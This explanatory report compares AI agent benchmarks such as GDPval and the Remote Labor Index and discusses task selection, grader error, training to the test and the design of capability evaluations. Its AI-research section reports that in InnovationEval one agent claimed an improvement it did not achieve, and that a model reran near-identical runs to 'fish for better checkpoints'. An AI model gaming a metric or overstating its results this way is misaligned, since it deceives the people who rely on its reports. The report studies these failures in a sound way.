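Results from two agent tests can differ as widely as either differs from an exposure rating. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety reports that it scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work. Someone who saw only the GDPval score might think that high exposure ratings are about right, while someone who saw only the freelance score might blame the ratings for a gap that comes largely from the choice of test.

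The model was the same, so the difference of nearly 70 points must come from the work in each test, the standard of success, the graders or the harness. The kind of work is probably the main reason. Weak harnesses and careless grading matter too, but the errors researchers have measured are much smaller than 70 points.

### Why do GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ?

The table compares the two tests. GDPval's times and values are for the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released.

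| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Could it explain the lower freelance scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts adapted their own work | Freelancers sold samples of finished projects | Partly, through the kind of work |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, videos, designs and audio | Probably the main reason |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours | Only a little |
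| Median value | $175 | $200 | No |
| Standard | An expert ranks the AI's work above a professional's or level with it | A reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief as well as the professional's | Probably not |
| Average grading time | More than an hour | 11 minutes | Probably not, since hurried graders tend to miss faults |
| Harness in 2025 | Web search and coding tools, or the chatbot's own website | A command line or basic desktop, with a one-hour limit | Partly |

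The length of the tasks doesn't explain much of the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on GDPval tasks of less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But on the Remote Labor Index, agents did no better on short projects than on long ones, so removing the long projects would leave the scores about as low.

The freelance test's standard doesn't seem stricter than GDPval's either. In GDPval, the AI loses whenever a grader prefers the human's work, even if the AI's work is usable. Experts judged almost half of GPT-5's losing results usable. The freelance test is more lenient in one respect, because Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to excuse minor flaws in the AI's work if the professional's work had similar ones. Grading GDPval by whether a client would accept the work would probably raise the AI's scores and widen the gap between the two tests.

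The remaining difference between the tests is the kind of work they include. One freelance project, which took a professional 60 hours, is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations from a few photographs. Another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment from a spreadsheet and some international standards. Brand and Burnham attribute the low freelance scores partly to AI models' general weakness with images, sound and video.

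The file format seems to matter less than the skill the task requires. GDPval's win rates were low even when the output was plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs. An agent can make all of those files by writing code, but to animate earbuds, it also has to judge how a moving object looks.

Experiments have isolated the effects of only a few of the smaller differences between the tests. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the freelance projects in two harnesses. It completed 1.7% with a command line and 0.8% with a simulated desktop, but that is four projects against two, so the difference could easily be chance. When a prompt told GPT-5 to check its work on GDPval, it looked at its finished pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

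Nobody has run both sets of tasks with the same harness and graders, so the argument that the gap comes from the kind of work depends mostly on ruling out other explanations.

### Which kinds of work do the tests cover?

If the kind of work matters this much, a test's score depends heavily on which tasks its designers included. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues examined 43 agent tests, with 72,342 tasks in total, in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They had GPT-5 match a sample of the tasks to O*NET's job families and work activities. Most of the testing effort went into one job family, computer and mathematical work (mainly programming), which accounts for 7.6% of US employment.

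Other office work gets little attention, even though much of it takes place on a computer:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think test designers favour work that is easy to describe and to check automatically. A program can check whether code works, but not whether a manager handled a dispute well. Dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, hardly appears in the tests.

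The study measures where test designers put their effort, not how much influence each test has. Three of the 43 tests supply about two-thirds of the 72,342 tasks. The Remote Labor Index contributed only nine projects because its designers keep nearly all of its projects private. GDPval is also small but had the widest coverage, with 48% of the kinds of work and 59% of the skills in the researchers' classification.

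Raters give high exposure to management, legal work and computing, but because agent tests concentrate on programming, only computing has plenty of test results to compare with the ratings. If agents are better at programming than at most other things, an average across many tests would also overstate how well they do office work in general. Wang and colleagues found that agents could handle more complex tasks in computing, business and office work than in most other fields, although their success in software fell sharply as tasks became more complex.

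The Remote Labor Index has the opposite bias. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and they also left out business writing and sales copy. Evaluators had to be able to view every result in a web browser, which ruled out desktop software and some other programming. These choices make AI's score lower than it would be on freelance work as a whole, though they make sense for a test meant to track progress, since tasks that AI already does well leave little improvement to measure.

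The size of this effect depends on how common the excluded work is. If writing made up a tenth of all freelance projects and Fable 5 could do 80% of it, including it would raise the model's score from 15.8% to about 22%. The one-tenth and 80% figures are invented, but the example suggests that the exclusion could matter without coming close to explaining the gap with GDPval.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that their mix of projects is much closer to real freelance work than earlier tests were. But their comparison counts Upwork's categories, not the number of jobs in each. They acknowledge that counting jobs would give more weight to software work, which agents tend to do well.

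None of the index's 23 categories is accounting or bookkeeping. A low score on making videos is weak evidence about whether AI can check the ledgers of the accountant in the earlier examples. GDPval's accounting tasks are much more relevant.

APEX-Agents used AI models to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell whether the tasks still resemble ordinary professional work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject sampling work by its share of GDP or by O*NET occupation. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to earn the most money, such as chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity, and left out government, real estate and insurance.

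The best model scored 12% on GDPx in November 2026. Nine months earlier, an older model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 74% on GDPval. The later score is lower because GDPx was built to be difficult, so it is weak evidence against exposure ratings for ordinary jobs.

### Weak harnesses, small budgets and broken tasks

Several faults in tests make agents look less capable than they are, and the early Remote Labor Index had some of them. Agents had one hour for projects that had taken professionals days, and their computers had little of the relevant software. Some programs designers rely on, such as Photoshop, don't run on the Linux systems the agents used. In the command-line harness, agents made videos with a separate Google model, Veo 3, so the videos were affected by that model's trouble with rendering text.

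Budgets were also small, with the agents spending an average of $2.34 per project on work for which the professionals had charged an average of $633. In the July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The larger limit wasn't necessarily an unfair advantage, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text and the Center wanted most projects to finish within the limit.

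But better results may cost more. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the average professional's fee. It presumably spent less, but the automation rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is cheaper than a freelancer.

The Center didn't publish results for an old model in the new setup, which would have shown how much these changes contributed to the progress since 2025. One earlier result suggests that a longer time limit and more software aren't enough, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only about 4%. The critic agent and the larger budgets came later and may have helped more.

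The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 has fewer confounding factors, because both ran in Claude Code with the critic. Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and most of that difference is probably because Fable 5 is a better model.

Missing data had little effect on Fable 5's score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the testers had evaluated the model on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. Its score at that point was 16.1%, or 35 successes. Even if it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center's later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 completed three of the 22.

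A bigger problem is that there are no results for models newer than Fable 5, so the current rate is probably above 15.8%.

Results on other agent tests also depend on the harness. The Decoder describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 scored very differently on programming tests depending on the software around it, and adds that many small differences in setup can accumulate. Readers often can't check for this. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on agent tests averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older question-and-answer tests. None of the eight reported the cost of running the agents. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and only once, so the averages are rough, but the missing cost figures are easy to verify.

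Tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an audit of the widely used programming test SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. If the broken tasks reject every solution, even a perfect agent can't score above 70%, and an agent that scores 60% has solved 86% of the working tasks. Broken tasks that accept wrong solutions would raise scores instead. Older tests have similar problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in popular mathematics tests at rates from 2% to 42%.

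Graders can also wrongly reject good work. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked the evaluations of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no acceptable result that the evaluators had rejected. With only 50 checks, they could rule out only a wrongful rejection rate above 5.8%, so an agent with a reported score of 2.5% could in principle have deserved about 8%. An error of that size would be larger than the score itself but would not bring the result anywhere near GDPval's.

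Outsiders have little chance of settling the question, because 230 of the 240 projects are private. Stewart announced in the October 8, 2026, edition of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had begun reviewing the quality of AI tests. Epoch AI labels each test verified, flawed or "not enough info". The test by Mazeika and colleagues is labeled "not enough info", perhaps partly because the projects are private, but keeping them private also stops AI companies from training their models on them.

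### Tidy tasks, lenient graders and training for the test

Other faults make agents look more capable than they would be in an office. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give an agent only the information it needs for the task. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients. Its best score in February 2026 was 30%, although its tasks take people only about two hours. The irrelevant files may be one reason for the low score, but the tasks were also chosen to be hard. Brand and Burnham also suspect that a clumsy harness with 79 tools held the agents back.

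Some tasks get easier with time. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set in a period that has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. The professional had to work with what was known then, but a newer agent with web access can look up what happened.

Lenient grading can have a much larger effect. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. It then tried the judge on two models it hadn't used for the adjustment:

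| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 15. The judge also overstated how much the models had improved. Its scores were about six times as high for the newer models as for the earlier ones, while the human scores only a little more than doubled. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help determine which of two agents is better, but not how much work either can do.

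An AI judge needs many of the same skills to grade the work as an agent needs to do it. To check a 3D model, a judge has to open it in the right program, turn it around, look inside it and know what a professional would have made. Agents are still weak at this, so a judge built from an agent misses the faults that the working agent missed. Such a judge would pass work like GPT-5.5's attractive picture of a bathroom, which hid a misshapen 3D model. Adjusting the judge on older AI models' work doesn't help much, because their failures were easier to see.

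AI may be a much better judge of written work. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI models could find in research papers that evaluate government policies. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. The 99% is for papers with a single error, and a model that finds every error may also object to things that are right. But the improvement suggests AI graders could become reliable for reports and memos well before they can judge an animation.

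AI grading of GDPval doesn't yet provide a current acceptance rate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a Google model to compare different models' answers to the public GDPval tasks. It doesn't compare those answers with a professional's work, so it can rank the models but can't measure how often any model's work matches a professional's.

AI companies can also raise scores by training for particular tests. TechTalks' *AI benchmarks are confusing* says that companies are reportedly paying experts large sums to write training examples for specific tests. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers know much more about raising a given score than about building a meaningful test. Reused questions can also inflate scores, because models may have seen the answers in training. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*,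 a review of tests for language models, found that 38% of them reuse questions from existing tests or exams.

Between autumn 2025 and February 2026, the top GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 74%, while the top score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, rose only from 2.5% to about 4%. GDPval scores may have risen more because developers can study 220 public GDPval tasks but only ten from the Remote Labor Index. Real progress in office work or the greater difficulty of the freelance projects would produce the same pattern, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

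TechTalks also suspects companies of creating tests that their own models excel at, and gives OpenAI's GDPval as an example. The evidence for that is weak. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score when OpenAI published GDPval, and Brand and Burnham thought in February that Anthropic's newest model might well beat OpenAI's if OpenAI tested it.

A model that has trained for a test by practising on thousands of quarterly reports may really be better at quarterly reports, just as a trainee accountant would be. Its score becomes misleading when people assume the skill extends to work the model hasn't practised. An exposure rating covers a whole kind of work, including its unusual cases, so a high score on practised examples is weaker support for the rating than it appears.

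## How should capability evaluations be designed?

Most causes of the gap suggest a change evaluators could make. If a score depends on which tasks the designers chose, evaluators can draw tasks at random from a defined list of work. They can also run an agent several times if it succeeds one day and fails the next. Existing tests already include some of these measures, but GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, Agents' Last Exam and the Epoch Automation Reports each leave out several.

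Cost is probably the main reason. By GDPval's figures, an expert's time costs about $361 for doing a task and $86 for reviewing a model's attempt. A test with 100 tasks, one attempt at each and one grader would therefore cost about $45,000. The table uses the same figures to estimate roughly how much each improvement would add to the cost.

| Design choice | Problem it addresses | Extra cost for 100 tasks | Who already does it |
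|---|---|---|---|
| Draw tasks from a defined list of work | Designers favour work that is easy to test or hard for AI | Experts' time to write instances of whatever tasks come up | The MIT study, for written O*NET tasks |
| Test AI both alone and with a worker | Ratings describe assisted work, and agent tests describe unaided work | Up to $36,000 for experts to do every task again with AI | GDPval tests AI alone but only estimates the assisted case |
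| Vary the information supplied | Prompts omit things that workers know | $8,600 to grade each extra version | Tian and colleagues, with and without house rules |
| Repeat runs | One success may be luck | $8,600 per repeat with human graders, much less with software | APEX-Agents, with eight runs per task |
| Record review time, repair time and the severity of errors | Some failures take minutes to fix and others do serious harm | About $6,000 if 60 failed results take two hours each to repair | GDPval, except for repair time |
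| Report several quality thresholds | "Acceptable" can mean usable or as good as an expert's work | Almost nothing | The MIT study, with three thresholds |
| Publish the harness and budget | Better software and more spending raise scores | Almost nothing | The Center for AI Safety, in its July update |
| Retest on new models | Scores quickly go out of date | $8,600 per model, plus new tasks if the old ones leak | The Epoch Automation Reports |

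### Which tasks to test

If an evaluation's tasks are drawn at random from a larger list, its score can be used to estimate performance on the whole list. For example, an agent that completes 30% of a random sample from a list of everything accountants do can probably do about 30% of the tasks on the list. If the designers picked the tasks themselves, the 30% applies only to the tasks they picked.

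The tasks on the list also need weights. When Wang and colleagues sampled tasks from large agent tests, they added five at a time until new batches brought in few new kinds of work. This is an easy way to get variety, but it counts a task that accountants do once a year as much as one they do every day. To estimate how much of an accountant's work AI can do, an evaluator has to weight the results by how much time accountants spend on each task, as exposure indices try to do.

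Evaluators won't have the tools to test some tasks on the list. The text-only exams by del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler covered only 7% of the tasks they started with. By their count, 225 of the 2,058 tasks need no tools, and another 1,174 need some combination of tool calls, computer use and a web browser. An agent with all three would therefore have the tools for about two-thirds of the tasks. Evaluators should publish the share they couldn't test, since readers may otherwise assume a score covers the whole occupation.

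Language models can write test tasks much more cheaply than experts can, which let Mertens and colleagues collect more than 17,000 ratings covering over 3,000 O*NET tasks by March 2026. But Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated tests contain only simplified fragments of real work. A reasonable compromise is to have a model write the tasks and people in the occupation reject the unrealistic ones, as the MIT researchers did.

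### What to vary and what to record

Testing AI with a worker is the most expensive item in the table because several people have to do the same task, some with AI and some without, to find out whether AI speeds it up. A cheaper option is to time experts as they repair the results that failed when AI worked alone. This would supply the figure missing from GDPval's calculation and show whether a task can be exposed even though AI usually fails at it.

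Varying the information available to an agent helps explain why it fails. An evaluator could give the agent the same task in three versions: with all the facts in the prompt, with the facts in the files, and with some facts missing altogether. An agent that succeeds only with the first version has trouble finding information. If it fails all three, it probably lacks the skill, and better documentation won't help much.

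Repeat runs show whether an agent is reliable, but adding tasks is a better way to make an average score more precise. GPT-5.2's results on APEX-Agents varied much more between tasks than between runs of the same task. If that is typical, 100 tasks with eight runs each would give the average success rate a standard error (its typical distance from the true value due to chance) of about 3.5 percentage points. Using the same number of runs to test 800 tasks once each would reduce it to about 1.5 points. An evaluator who wants to measure both reliability and average success can run every task once and repeat a random subset.

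Evaluations need large samples to detect rare, serious errors. About one in 55 of GPT-5's GDPval results was catastrophic. At that rate, a test with 100 results would have a 16% chance of including no catastrophic ones, and its designers might conclude that such errors don't happen.

Thresholds are useful for success rates as well as for the quality of each result. Wang and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete at a success rate the user chooses, and they measure complexity by the number of steps. An agent might not be reliable enough to write a whole machine learning program for someone who needs 80% success. In that case, Wang and colleagues would split the program into simpler parts for the agent to write. That only helps if checking and combining the parts takes less time than writing the program.

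Publishing the harness and budget is easy, so there is little excuse for leaving them out, yet outsiders often can't tell how a test works. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced that Epoch AI had verified one test in a new batch, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.

### Combining cheap ratings with costly tests

A language model can rate 1,000 one-line task descriptions for a few dollars, while testing the same tasks at GDPval's prices would cost almost $450,000. Evaluators can rate every task and test a sample.

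Suppose that raters call 700 of the 1,000 tasks exposed. An evaluator who can afford 100 tests picks 70 of the exposed tasks and 30 of the others at random. Graders accept 35 results from the exposed group (50%) and 3 from the other group (10%). The estimated acceptance rate for the whole list is:

(0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.38, or 38%

This is stratified sampling: dividing a population into groups, sampling each one and weighting the results by the groups' sizes. The standard error is:

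√(0.7² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 70 + 0.3² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 30) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points

A simple random sample of 100 tasks, chosen without looking at the ratings, would have a standard error of:

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

Without the ratings, the evaluator would have to test about 117 tasks to get down to 4.5 points. The 17 extra tests would cost more than $7,000 at GDPval's prices, so the ratings save much more than they cost, even though they improve the estimate only a little.

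The improvement is small because the ratings don't predict the results well. If graders had accepted 38% of the results in both groups, the ratings would have been useless and the standard error would have stayed at 4.9 points. Even if AI had failed every unexposed task and the overall rate had still been 38%, the standard error would have fallen only to 4.2 points, because AI could have done only 380 of the 700 tasks rated exposed and the ratings wouldn't have shown which ones.

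If an evaluator used all 100 tests on exposed tasks, they would have to guess how AI does on the other 300 tasks. The estimate would be 35% if they assumed that AI always fails on those tasks, and 50% if they assumed that it does as well as on exposed ones. The MIT study has this problem because it tested only tasks that had passed GPT-4's filter. Testing a few more exposed tasks is fine, and testing 80 exposed tasks and 20 others would lower the standard error slightly, to 4.4 points.

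Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, can use any kind of prediction. The evaluator predicts the result of every task on the list, tests a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the predictions:

estimate = average prediction for all tasks + average of (result − prediction) for the tested tasks

Suppose the evaluator predicts success (1) for every exposed task and failure (0) for the rest. The average prediction is 0.70. If the tests come out as before, the average result is 0.38, the correction is −0.32 and the estimate is again 38%. The correction removes the ratings' upward bias, but it can't make them informative. The standard error is now 5.3 points, larger than if the evaluator had ignored the ratings. Predicting 0.5 for exposed tasks and 0.1 for the others would bring it back to 4.5. Later versions of the method give poor predictions less weight, so they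 add less error.

The same correction could make AI graders more useful. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human evaluators did. If the judge graded all the projects and people regraded a random sample, researchers could subtract the average difference from the judge's overall acceptance rate. The sample has to come from the model being tested, because the Center's adjustment for older models didn't work for newer ones.

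The kind of product a task calls for may predict agents' performance better than the task's exposure rating does. The difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index suggests that it matters a great deal. For example, if half the tasks on a list produced documents, with an acceptance rate of 60%, and half produced videos or 3D models, with a rate of 5%, grouping them by product would reduce the number of tests needed for the same precision by about a third. These rates are invented, but evaluators could estimate real ones from a small pilot. They would have to update the predictions as AI improves, as Mouchel and colleagues recommend for exposure ratings.

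### Measuring the automation of AI research

AI's ability to do AI research matters for safety as well as for jobs. If AI systems could do most of the work of improving AI, progress might speed up too much for safety measures to keep pace. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide which safeguards their systems need. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has gone further, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

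O*NET isn't detailed enough for this purpose. Its closest occupation to AI researcher is computer and information research scientist, and the first task it lists for that occupation is essentially solving hardware and software problems, which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a better list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Anson Ho and two co-authors split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They then rated how much of each task current AI automates.

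| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up or polishing a text |
| 2 | Meaningful help with parts of the task, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large parts of the task, under close human direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
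| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Unlike the 2023 exposure labels, this scale distinguishes between helping a researcher and replacing one. But the ratings are still judgements, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. The list may also become outdated if AI systems do research differently from people. For example, they might not need to write memos if they can share their findings in other ways.

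OpenAI's researchers give real work to agents every day, so the company can observe what outsiders have to guess. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* used Epoch AI's list to classify that work. The agents were producing more in every category than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

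OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) updates the success rates. The table gives the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Research tasks given to agents | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
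| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% from August to mid-October |

An average for all AI research would hide the 54-point difference between the last two rows. Epoch AI's list avoids this by treating such tasks separately. The next step would be to check whether tasks with higher ratings also have higher success rates at OpenAI. A success rate of 79% seems closer to a rating of 4 than 5, since someone still has to find the roughly one attempt in five that fails.

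*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes 75% of serving-code tasks as failures, but agents may have finished some of them with a researcher's help. Such help was common on longer tasks. In the months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

The bigger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and they probably keep many of the hardest ones. Suppose they hand over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents would succeed on only 10% of the rest. The success rate on all such tasks would be 28%, not 46%:

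(0.5 × 0.46) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.28

The choice of tasks can also distort the trend. If researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate their progress. OpenAI cautions that such changes may have affected its comparison between March and October. OpenAI could reduce this problem by occasionally giving agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers would normally do themselves.

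Even perfectly accurate success rates for individual tasks wouldn't show how much faster research gets. If AI made 80% of the work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research would be about 3.6 times as fast, and the unchanged 20% would take up most of the time. This matters for safety because the hardest tasks limit the speed-up, but research can still accelerate a great deal long before AI can do all of it.

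Testing agents on whole research projects can show whether they can combine the separate tasks successfully. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they haven't seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access.

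Neither agent came close to matching the human researchers. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of their improvement, but its method slowed training down, and some of the gain came from repeating nearly identical runs until one happened to score well. Without those effects, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 claimed an improvement but achieved no real one. Its notes describe the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of a model. A manager who relied on either agent's write-up would have overestimated what it had achieved, so the results should include the time needed to check such claims.

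Owen and Bye also varied what the agents knew about the original paper. They gave it to Fable 5, and they tested two newer models that had apparently seen it in training. None of them matched the paper's results, which suggests that the agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Retesting also takes more work once models have learned the answer, because the test no longer measures invention and the evaluators have to find a new paper.

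InnovationEval has covered only one invention so far, so the 15% is a very rough guide to research in general. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's 46%, because an agent can do many of the tasks a researcher gives it and still be unable to run a project from start to finish.

### Upper-bound tests and typical-use tests

The right design also depends on which mistake would be worse. An accountant choosing an agent wants to know how it will perform with her software and her budget. If a test underestimates it, she loses some time she could have saved. Someone deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards wants to know the most it could do for a determined user. If a test misses a dangerous capability, a company may release the model without the protection it needs.

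| | Typical-use test | Upper-bound test |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | What most users have | The best that experts can build |
| Budget | What the work is worth to an ordinary user | As much as a determined user might spend |
| Attempts | One, or success every time | Many, counting the best |
| Information | What a worker would normally supply | Everything that might help |
| Tasks to emphasise | Common ones | Those that would do the most harm |

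Repeated runs can measure both whether an agent can complete a task at all and whether it does so consistently. On CoworkerBench's simulated workdays, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 84% of the tasks in at least one of three runs and 50% in all three. The 50% figure is more relevant to an employer who needs consistent work. For a dangerous task, the 84% would matter more, because an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one.

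Safety decisions call for caution because missing a dangerous capability can do much more harm than imposing unnecessary safeguards. Suppose it would do 20 times as much harm. Safeguards that work are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, so waiting until the capability is more likely than not would be a serious mistake.

False alarms still matter, because a developer that restricted every model on weak evidence would hold up useful work, including safety research. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of the scale. After preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, the company allowed the model to run only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the GPU capacity used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted to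 other models, which offset about 85% of the decline and left the total amount of computing almost unchanged.

A test can't establish an upper bound on what an agent can do. A success proves that the agent can do a task, but a failure shows only that the testers didn't get it to succeed with the harness and budget they used. Small samples add uncertainty, since an agent that fails all 30 tests from a group of tasks that raters consider beyond AI might still be able to do nearly 10% of the tasks in that group.

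Safety evaluators should run extra tests on dangerous tasks with low ratings, because a wrong rating would do the most damage there. This differs from estimating an average, where running fewer tests on low-rated tasks makes the estimate slightly more precise. Evaluators should also repeat their tests of these dangerous tasks when a better harness appears, even if the model hasn't changed.
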